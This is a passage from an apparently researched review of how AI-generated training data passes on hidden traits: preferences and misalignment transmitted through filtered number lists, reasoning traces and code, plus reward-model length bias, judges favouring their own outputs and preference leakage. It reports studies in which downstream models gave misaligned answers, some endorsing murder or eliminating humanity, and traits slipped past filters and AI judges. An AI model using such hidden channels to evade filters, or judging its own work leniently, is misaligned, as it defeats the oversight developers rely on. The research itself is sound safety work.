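5. They asked the downstream model for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 200 times each.

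GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and all ten downstream models named their generator's favourite more often after training.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Numbers from a generator without a system prompt caused no comparable shift, so training on numbers alone isn't enough. Numbers from generators that favoured other animals didn't increase the model's preference for the target animal. The training left the model's general ability mostly intact, lowering its score on the MMLU exam by four points.

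Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order matters, not just how often each one appears. The preference also passed through short Python programs, even after filters removed any program that contained the animal's name or that GPT-4.1 flagged as hinting at it.

The effect was usually weaker when the researchers asked for stories or used multiple-choice questions. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, it was large for a few animals, such as cats and penguins, but weak or absent for most.

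### Harmful behaviour

After testing a harmless preference for owls, Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 this way and had it generate lists of numbers. They then removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

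The downstream model gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time to neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The rate was below 1% for models trained on numbers from either of two control generators, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for teaching.

The researchers also had the generators write out their reasoning on school math problems. They kept only traces that reached the right answer and that an AI judge rated as free of misalignment. These filters removed 56% of the misaligned generator's traces, compared with 12% and 23% for the controls. A model trained on the misaligned generator's remaining traces gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Some of its answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity.

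In both tests, the researchers added a line to each question that made it resemble the training prompts, and they report that this increased the effect. The rates in ordinary conversation would probably be lower.

### Could the data contain hidden references?

Cloud and colleagues found no evidence that the numbers refer to owls in some code that the filters missed. If a model could read such a code, it should also react to the numbers in its prompt. They put the training examples into the prompt of GPT-4.1 nano, in some tests the entire dataset, and the model never became more likely to choose the target animal. A model asked to work out the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance.

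The preference seldom passed between models that had started from different parameters. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted preferences to each other, and according to an OpenAI developer, those two share a starting point. This suggests that the data contained no readable reference to the preference, since such a reference should mean the same thing to any model and so work on the others too.

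Later experiments support this with larger differences between models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), training a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a version that favored cats raised its rate of "cat" answers from 2% to about 68%. Training four Qwen2.5 models of other sizes on the same numbers raised the rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

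However, traits can also pass between unrelated models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Llama model named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. A Qwen model trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%.

Hidden references are harder to rule out in prose than in numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, researchers have also transmitted preferences through filtered answers to everyday requests, and these preferences do cross between model families. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, generated by a model that favoured Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word that hinted at it, such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated a new dataset and filtered it with a different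 AI judge, models trained on it named Catholicism about half as often. Some of the transfer therefore came from ordinary meaning that the first filter had missed. The number experiments are better evidence for a hidden channel, because digits and punctuation can contain few hints about owls.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, imitating a generator on any data moves a model towards the generator's trait. Let both models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and let $L_G$ be the loss that gives the generator its trait, for example by penalising answers other than "owl". The generator takes one small training step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces this loss fastest:

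$$\theta_G = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_G, \qquad \Delta_G = -\nabla L_G(\theta_0).$$

The downstream model then takes one training step, $\alpha\,\Delta_D$, towards the generator's outputs on inputs that may have nothing to do with owls. The theorem has two parts. First, for a small enough $\varepsilon$,

$$\Delta_D \cdot \Delta_G \ge 0,$$

which means that the downstream model never moves against the generator's direction. Second, unless this product is exactly zero for every $\varepsilon$, the downstream model improves on the generator's own loss:

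$$L_G(\theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_D) < L_G(\theta_0).$$

The reason is easiest to see for a model with a single output $f_\theta(x)$ that trains on half the squared error.

1. The generator's small step changes its output on an input $x$ by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_G$, where $\nabla f(x)$ describes how the output responds to each parameter.
2. Since the downstream model started from the same parameters, this change is the whole gap between its output and its target. Its training step is therefore
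$$\Delta_D \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_G)\,\nabla f(x)\right].$$
3. Multiplying by the generator's direction gives
$$\Delta_D\cdot\Delta_G \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[(\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_G)^2\right],$$
an average of squares, which can't be negative.
4. A small move that points partly along $\Delta_G$ lowers $L_G$, because $\Delta_G$ is the direction in which that loss falls fastest.

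This argument only requires the inputs $x$ to produce outputs that depend on some of the parameters that the generator's training changed, so the inputs don't have to be about owls.

The argument holds only if the two models start from the same parameters and the training steps are small. If the starting parameters differ, the gap in step 2 is mostly the difference between the starting models, so the downstream model learns roughly what it would have learned from the generator before the generator had the trait. The argument's approximations are inaccurate for large steps.

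The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't predict a rise from 12% to 60%. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments also depart from its assumptions. They trained for many steps, on filtered samples of the generator's output instead of its full probabilities. In the main owl experiment, a system prompt gave the generator its preference, so its parameters hadn't changed. But they got similar results with generators they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal, which is closer to what the theorem assumes.

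### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues built a much simpler example with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has ten ordinary outputs, one per digit, and some extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. They trained the generator on pictures of digits, using only the ordinary outputs. The extra outputs changed too, because they depend on the same inner layers.

The downstream model started as a copy of the untrained network. It learned to match the generator's extra outputs on images of random noise, and never saw a digit or a label during training. Its ordinary outputs still identified real digits far more often than chance. With enough extra outputs, it was almost as accurate as the generator.

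This works because training the downstream model to match the extra outputs makes its shared inner layers more like the generator's. Its connections from those layers to the ten digit outputs received no training, but they had the same random starting values as the generator's. A network with different starting values learned nothing useful about digits. When the researchers first trained such a network to imitate the untrained generator, it showed part of the effect, reaching about 37% accuracy in a version with only three extra outputs.

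That last result matters in practice because developers often train one model to imitate another. Imitation might make two models with different origins similar enough for traits to pass between them, though the researchers demonstrated this only in the digit network.

### How a number could carry a preference

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose that some tokens are entangled. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only a few thousand internal dimensions, so some unrelated tokens have to overlap. If "owl" overlaps with "087", making either one more probable also makes the other more probable. A generator that favours owls would then write "087" slightly too often, and a model that learned to write "087" more often would also become more likely to answer "owl".

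Zur and colleagues tested the link directly by telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, which raised the share of "cat" answers from 1% to 90%. They also found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were unusually common in the data from that animal's generator. But when they stopped GPT-4.1 nano from writing low-probability tokens, which they expected to include most of the entangled ones, the success rate for owls fell only from 60% to about 28%.

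Entanglement also doesn't explain how selective the preference is. Blank and colleagues point out that a model trained on a cat-lover's numbers doesn't answer "cat" when asked for its *least* favourite animal, as it might if training had only made the word more probable everywhere. They also cite experiments by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which the preference transferred even when the data contained no entangled tokens.

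Schrodi and colleagues attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions where models with different preferences would generate different tokens. At most positions in a number list, a model that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would choose the same next digit, so those positions don't show which one wrote the list. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference no longer transferred when Schrodi and colleagues left the divergence tokens out of the training loss.

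Divergence tokens show where in the data the signal is, but not how a few unusual digits turn into a liking for owls. Blank and colleagues offer an answer based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. They averaged the difference that the system prompt makes to these activations $h$ over many number prompts $x$:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right].$$

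Adding a vector like this to a model's activations can change its behaviour, so researchers call it a steering vector. Blank and colleagues found that training on the generator's numbers shifts the downstream model's activations in nearly the same direction. Almost none of the preference transferred when they removed $v$ from the generator while it wrote the numbers. Removing the learned direction from the trained downstream model eliminated more than half of its preference. The vector affects both what a model writes about animals and which digits it chooses, so a downstream model can learn it from digits alone.

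This would explain why the two models need to share a base, since the same direction means different things in different models. It could also explain why only some animal preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found that a preference usually transferred if adding its vector directly made the model name the animal. For rabbits and frogs, the preference didn't transfer and adding the vector didn't make the model name the animal. But Feng and colleagues later transmitted both preferences in the same model after adjusting the training settings, so a failed transfer doesn't show that a preference can't be transmitted.

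The steering-vector account is incomplete in other ways too. It doesn't explain the transfer in the digit network, which learned nothing when Blank and colleagues let it change only the constants added at each layer, the nearest equivalent of a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the parameters of both models made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as a sign that the transfer relies on parameter structure that has no meaning of its own.

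### The dispute over fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a side effect of one training method. Developers often fine-tune a large model by leaving its original parameters alone and training a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. For a table of parameters $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA,$$

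where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $a$ sets the size of the change. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. If $d$ is 4,000, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 trains only 64,000.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at different ranks. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the generator's favourite animal.

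| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 29.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 |

The effect peaked at a different rank for each animal and was weaker at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check how far the original GPT-4.1 results depend on the fine-tuning method.

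In November 2026, Feng and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low-rank adapters need a higher one. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a model that preferred cats, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning.

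Full fine-tuning did transmit the preference strongly once the training data included 500,000 different lists, though a preference for dogs required a million. Showing a model the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many adjustable parameters can memorise a small set of lists one by one. Memorising a larger set is harder, so it becomes easier to learn the one change that the lists share, which is the generator's preference.

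If this explanation is right, favouring simple solutions should strengthen the effect, and it did in tests. A model with a rank-128 adapter trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat. When training included a penalty on large parameter changes, it named the cat 78% of the time. Developers often use such penalties to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, but here the penalty made an unwanted change much larger.

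The reply shows that the effect doesn't depend on adapters, but it may overstate how often it would occur in practice. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would more likely choose the rate that trains the model to best predict unseen data. When the researchers did that, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

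The groups also disagreed about the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter, while Nief and colleagues found it with plain gradient descent too. Feng and colleagues found transfer with plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different lists but not when they used 10,000 repeated ones, so differences in data may also explain part of this disagreement.

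### Changing the system prompt

Nief and colleagues had a second objection, which the reply doesn't address. They trained their Qwen model with the default system prompt, which identified it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When they tested it with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, "cat" answers at rank 8 fell from 39.0% to 1.0%, and "eagle" answers at rank 128 fell from 71.9% to 11.7%. Feng and colleagues tested their models with the same default prompt they had used in training, so their results don't establish whether the preference would persist with a different one.

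The learned preference seems to attach to words that appear in both training and testing. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", most of the preference returned. When they moved the words from the system prompt to the user's message during testing, the preference for owls grew stronger.

This makes subliminal learning a poor way to change a model's behaviour across all situations. But if a developer releases the model with the default prompt, users would see the preference where it is strongest, and a test under a different prompt could miss it.

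### Whether the experiments contradict the theorem

The failures under full fine-tuning are consistent with the theorem. It covers any network and any training data, but its guarantee is limited to one small step, and the improvement can be too small to notice. Over thousands of further steps, a model can fit accidental features of its particular examples, which could cancel the small initial gain. The success with 500,000 lists fits this explanation, since accidental features matter less in a larger sample.

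The theorem fits the most successful experiments less well because they used adapters. It assumes that the generator and the downstream model can change the same parameters. An adapter restricts the downstream model's updates to a few directions, which may not include the generator's, so the guarantee no longer applies. Transfer through adapters therefore needs another explanation, such as the trait being simple enough to fit into one or two directions.

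Feng and colleagues found some support for that idea. For animal preferences, one or two directions in each table of parameters accounted for nearly all of the effect at low ranks. They also tested a more complex trait, answering in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. It passed best through adapters of rank 3 to 8 and not at all through full fine-tuning, even though the downstream model had matched the generator's full probabilities on more than 90,000 number lists. The theorem shows why such a transfer is possible, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular training run will produce one.

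### What changes when the bias isn't visible

Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, but *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless-looking generated text can pass on social stereotypes too.

Training on the number lists affected the model's choice of animal because the parameters that determine the next digit also help determine which animal it names. The weighted average that describes ordinary inheritance does not predict this effect. None of the number lists was a question about animals, so the generated share for such questions was zero, and so was the predicted error.

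A biography that presents nurses as women can teach that association to any model trained on it, while a preference hidden in numbers seldom passes to a model with a different base. But developers often train a model on its own output or that of a closely related model, as Li, Chen and colleagues did in their main bias-inheritance experiments and Proskurina and colleagues did in their biography loop. Some of the bias in those experiments may have passed through text that didn't express it, since neither study was designed to separate hidden from visible transmission.

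A developer who finds too few male nurses in a set of generated biographies can add some or remove some of the women. The number lists could not be corrected this way, because they never mentioned owls.

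## AI ratings used as the standard for good answers

Generated training data can also consist of judgements about which of two answers is better. Chatbot developers need many such judgements because most requests have no answer key. Human raters supplied them at first. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) recounts that researchers then showed that a model's ratings could replace people's on a large scale, and later had models score their own answers. If an AI rater prefers some answers for a bad reason, training treats that reason as part of what makes an answer good.

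### How comparisons become scores

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind. The researchers generated conversations that ended with two candidate replies, and a separate model, Qwen-3-32B, ranked them. To reduce noise, they collected 32 votes on each pair and used the majority verdict, dropping ties. This left more than 100,000 pairs each for helpful conversation and summarising.

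A rater can agree with itself on nearly every vote and still disagree with people, as the researchers point out. They compared an AI judge with two human annotators, and it agreed with each about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But that check covered only 50 comparisons per task, and the judge was a different model, which they used to test finished chatbots.

Developers usually fit another model, the reward model, to the comparisons so that it can score any new answer. It gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted winner:

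$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better-scoring answer 73%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the training loss from this formula:

$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\bigl(r(x_i,y_i^{\text{win}})-r(x_i,y_i^{\text{lose}})\bigr).$$

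This is again the log loss, so the best fit reproduces the frequencies in the data. If $A$ wins a fraction $m$ of its comparisons with $B$, its fitted score exceeds $B$'s by $\log\frac{m}{1-m}$, regardless of why it won.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

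$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

### A rater that likes long answers

Suppose an AI rater adds 0.5 to its score for the longer of two answers. If the answers are equally good, the rater picks the longer one with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. A reward model trained on these choices reproduces that 62% by scoring the longer answer 0.5 higher, just as it would if the longer answer were actually that much better. A longer answer that is worse by 0.3 still scores 0.2 higher.

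If a chatbot wrote the short and the long answer equally often before training, it would write the long one 73% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. The rater's preference for the long answer was mild, but the chatbot is trained to maximize its score, and longer answers reliably raise it.

Taking many votes makes this worse. If each of 32 independent votes favours the longer answer with probability 62%, the majority favours it in about 94% of the pairs that don't tie. The reward model would then fit a length bonus of about 2.8 instead of 0.5. Voting removes the rater's random variation but not its bias, so the labels look more reliable even though they are more biased.

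Real reward models tend to favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.37 between an answer's length and its score from a reward model based on Llama-8B. Part of this correlation may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user wanted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists features that are harder to justify, including exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and words repeated from the question. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how such biases can arise. If most of the preferred answers in a dataset share a polite tone, the reward model may favour politeness even when it is irrelevant to the request.

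Human ratings have similar faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which people rewarded flattery and in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the ratings. It also reports that two simple methods of removing the link between length and score made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer.

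### A taste for text written by models

An AI rater may also prefer text that sounds like a language model. In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Laurito and colleagues had five models write descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and a human-written one of the same item. For products, they picked the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did.

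In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the same data to test whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The analysis controlled for some writers being popular with every judge and for some judges choosing model-written text more often, regardless of which model wrote it. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true preference of five points, so any effect in these data was small.

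A developer could try to avoid a rater's bias towards its own writing by using a competitor's model instead, but Żatuchin's result suggests that the competitor's model would favour much the same writing. When a comparison set includes answers written by people, a rater with this bias will push the reward model towards the style of machine prose.

### Judges marking their own mistakes

Self-preference is clearer in tests where a program can check the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether answers met specific requirements, such as passing a software test or containing no commas. The study looked only at failed requirements and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

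On the programming problems, eight of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient towards their own output. The ratio of errors for GPT-5 was about 20 to 1, but the number of errors was probably small, because 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The standard there was a majority vote of five AI judges, because a program can't check qualities such as bedside manner.

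In tests on following instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked one answer against a list. Reward models normally learn from direct comparisons. Using a panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

A judge may approve its own wrong answer simply because it can't detect the error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier studies with a control. Wherever a judge's own answer had been wrong or inferior, they replaced it with a wrong or inferior answer to the same question from another model. On a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

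Across 37,448 evaluations, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods. About half of the results lost statistical significance, though several Qwen models and the largest Llama model still favoured their own outputs on some tasks. In training, errors from a judge that is merely unsure go in both directions and can partly cancel, but a preference for one writer biases the reward model in the same direction every time.

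### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a different model that learned from its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the students' answers to questions from two standard benchmarks.

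The researchers compared two judges at a time. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins according to judge $j$, where student $i$ learned from generator $i$. The leakage score averages the following quantity over the two students:

$$\frac{W_{ii}-\tfrac12(W_{ii}+W_{ij})}{\tfrac12(W_{ii}+W_{ij})}.$$

For two evenly matched students, a score of 24% means each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student 38%.

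| Student model | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | −0.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 27.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the two judges and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. The score compares judges only with each other, so a low score doesn't show that both were unbiased. If GPT-4o and Llama favor similar answers, they could both overrate the same student and still get a score of zero.

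Leakage was weaker between less closely related models. With Mistral as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the generators, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the generators, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same families. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

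When asked to identify their students, the judges did no better than guessing, so their bias did not depend on recognising them. A small classifier trained for the task was right 82% of the time about which of the three generators a student had learned from. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the bias probably comes from style.

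Those students had learned from complete answers. When the generators only rated pairs of answers, the leakage score was 5.2%. A smaller effect is plausible, because a rating only records a choice between two existing answers, while a written answer exposes the student to the generator's phrasing in every sentence. However, the researchers tested this with just one pair of generators and one student.

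When judges come from several companies, favouritism towards models from their own company seems to have little effect on the results. *CoEval* (2026) removed every judge that came from the same company as the model under test, and no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. However, removing judges this way can't correct a preference that all of them share.

### Students that outgrow their teachers' errors

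A model doesn't always copy the errors in its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed this at OpenAI by having small models teach large ones. They trained a weak model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on true labels to find out how well it could do. The share of the gap recovered is

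$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the loss that let the student keep its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

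A student model can become more accurate than the teacher that labels its training data because the student already has a lot of knowledge before it trains on those labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher at 70% and ends at 75%. Each model has knowledge the other lacks, and the student can combine its own with the teacher's.

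The result was much weaker for reward models, where the task was to predict which chatbot answer people preferred. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes.

### Which errors wash out

When 30% of a teacher's yes-or-no labels are wrong, the student's accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are random, 70% of the labels are right for every kind of question. A student with enough data then learns to give the right answer a probability of 70%, and it is right every time if it always chooses the more probable answer. If the teacher is instead wrong on every long question, and long questions make up 30% of the total, the student learns the wrong answers to those questions and is only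 70% accurate.

Comparisons between answers work the same way. If $A$ deserves to win with probability $m$ and a fraction $e$ of the verdicts are flipped at random, its observed rate of winning is

$$m' = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(m-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the errors weaken the preference but can't reverse it. A bonus for length can reverse it.

Burns and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels in different ways while keeping the error rate the same. Students often kept improving despite random errors, but they quickly learned errors that affected only the longest questions. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's verdict into each question so that students could easily copy it. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Larger students generally copied fewer of a weak teacher's natural mistakes, probably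 because those mistakes were hard to predict.

How easily the student can imitate an error matters as much as whether the error is systematic. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a student that fits the best linear combination of a fixed set of features. They split the teacher's error into a part $e_S$ that those features can represent and a part that they can't. With unlimited data, the student's mean squared error is

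$$R = A + \lVert e_S \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would have even with true labels. The rest of the teacher's error disappears, even if it is perfectly consistent. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same mean squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Generated labels alone can't show which case applies, though a small number of true labels can.

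In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that a student can improve on its teacher even when most of the teacher's error is bias. In the paper, bias means the error of a teacher too constrained to fit the truth. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a student to lose a rater's preference for long answers, since length is one of the easiest features for any model to represent.

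Social bias can also remain however many labels a student model gets from its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a teacher trained on data in which one group is a minority, and a student trained on the teacher's labels for new cases. If the minority's share is the same in the teacher's data and the student's, the student outperforms its teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform it with any number of labels. A developer who collects better-balanced cases for the student can therefore lose some of the expected gain, because the teacher's labels still reflect the old imbalance.

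Training a model on comparisons between two answers doesn't teach it the flaws they share, because those flaws don't affect which answer wins. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model, because the model learns from the difference between them. But if the preferred answers are usually longer, length is part of that difference.

### Recent attempts to filter the errors

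*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. Only the labels that the network rates most likely to be correct are kept. On multiple-choice questions, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen labels from a much weaker teacher. With the selected labels it scored 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it scored with true labels.

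The method needs true labels from a related dataset to train the network, and it worked less well when the type of task changed. The researchers tested it on general knowledge, mathematics and chess, where answers are right or wrong. There is rarely such a clear standard for deciding which of two chatbot replies is better.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic worked on that kind of judgement. Two of them spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine Claude agents then spent five days finding a method that recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the true labels as often as they liked, so those labels guided the search even though the student didn't train on them.

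When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The method used the strong model's preferences to correct the weak labels, but on this data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely, because they had the model choose between two answers with a single token and without reasoning first.

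## Why the downstream system cannot detect the problem

Researchers who train a student model on flawed labels can count the mistakes it copies because they keep the true labels for comparison. A developer who receives generated data that isn't marked as synthetic has no true labels, so any test score or fairness measure they compute from that data compares the model with more data from the same source.

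A larger model or a better test wouldn't reveal the bias, because a biased generator can produce exactly the records that an accurate survey would produce if the world were different.

### The argument step by step

In the lending example, 64% of the training records for group B show a repaid loan, although 80% of B's real borrowers repaid. Nobody can discover this from the records alone, for the following reasons:

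1. Training uses only the dataset $D$ and some random numbers, so the same records would produce the same kind of model whatever world they came from.
2. Different worlds can produce the same data. The rate in the data is the weighted average $m = (1-s)p + sg$ of B's real rate and the generator's. The developer can calculate $m$ from the records but not the three numbers behind it.
3. A test that uses only the data can't separate worlds that produce the same data. Suppose the groups repay equally often in one world and unequally in another, and both worlds produce datasets like $D$ with the same probability. For any test $T$,

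$$P(T(D)=\text{alarm}\mid\text{equal}) = P(T(D)=\text{alarm}\mid\text{unequal}).$$

If a test catches the biased generator 95% of the time, it also raises a false alarm on 95% of the faithful datasets.

Each situation below gives B a repayment rate of 64% in the data. Group A's real rate is always 80%.

| Situation | B's real rate | Generated share | Generator's rate for B | B's rate in the data |
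|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records only, unequal groups | 64% | 0% | – | 64% |
| Accurate generator, unequal groups | 64% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Harsh generator, equal groups | 80% | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Very harsh generator, equal groups | 80% | 50% | 48% | 64% |
| Generous generator, very unequal groups | 50% | 50% | 78% | 64% |

More data of the same kind doesn't help. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{equal}\mid D)}{P(\text{unequal}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{equal})}{P(\text{unequal})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{equal})}{P(D\mid\text{unequal})}.$$

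If both worlds produce the data with the same probability, the last fraction is 1, even with a million records. Someone who thought beforehand that the groups were twice as likely to be equal as not should still think so after seeing the data.

The difficulty predates the widespread use of generated data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities on which a decision should depend from what an institution can observe. For example, a university may want to admit students with perseverance, but it has only their answers to a survey about perseverance. The paper describes two opposite assumptions about this gap. Under "what you see is what you get", the observations match the real qualities. Under "we're all equal", groups have similar abilities and any observed difference comes from bias.

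An analyst might assume that data accurately reflect people's real qualities, or that groups don't differ in those qualities. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* treats both as assumptions because nobody can observe the real qualities directly. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies this to biased arrest records. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an analyst who has only those records can't tell whether the groups really differ.

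### Explanations that the data can exclude

Real loan files have many columns, and a generator must get the relationships between them right for its output to match a possible world. Richer data can therefore rule out some explanations.

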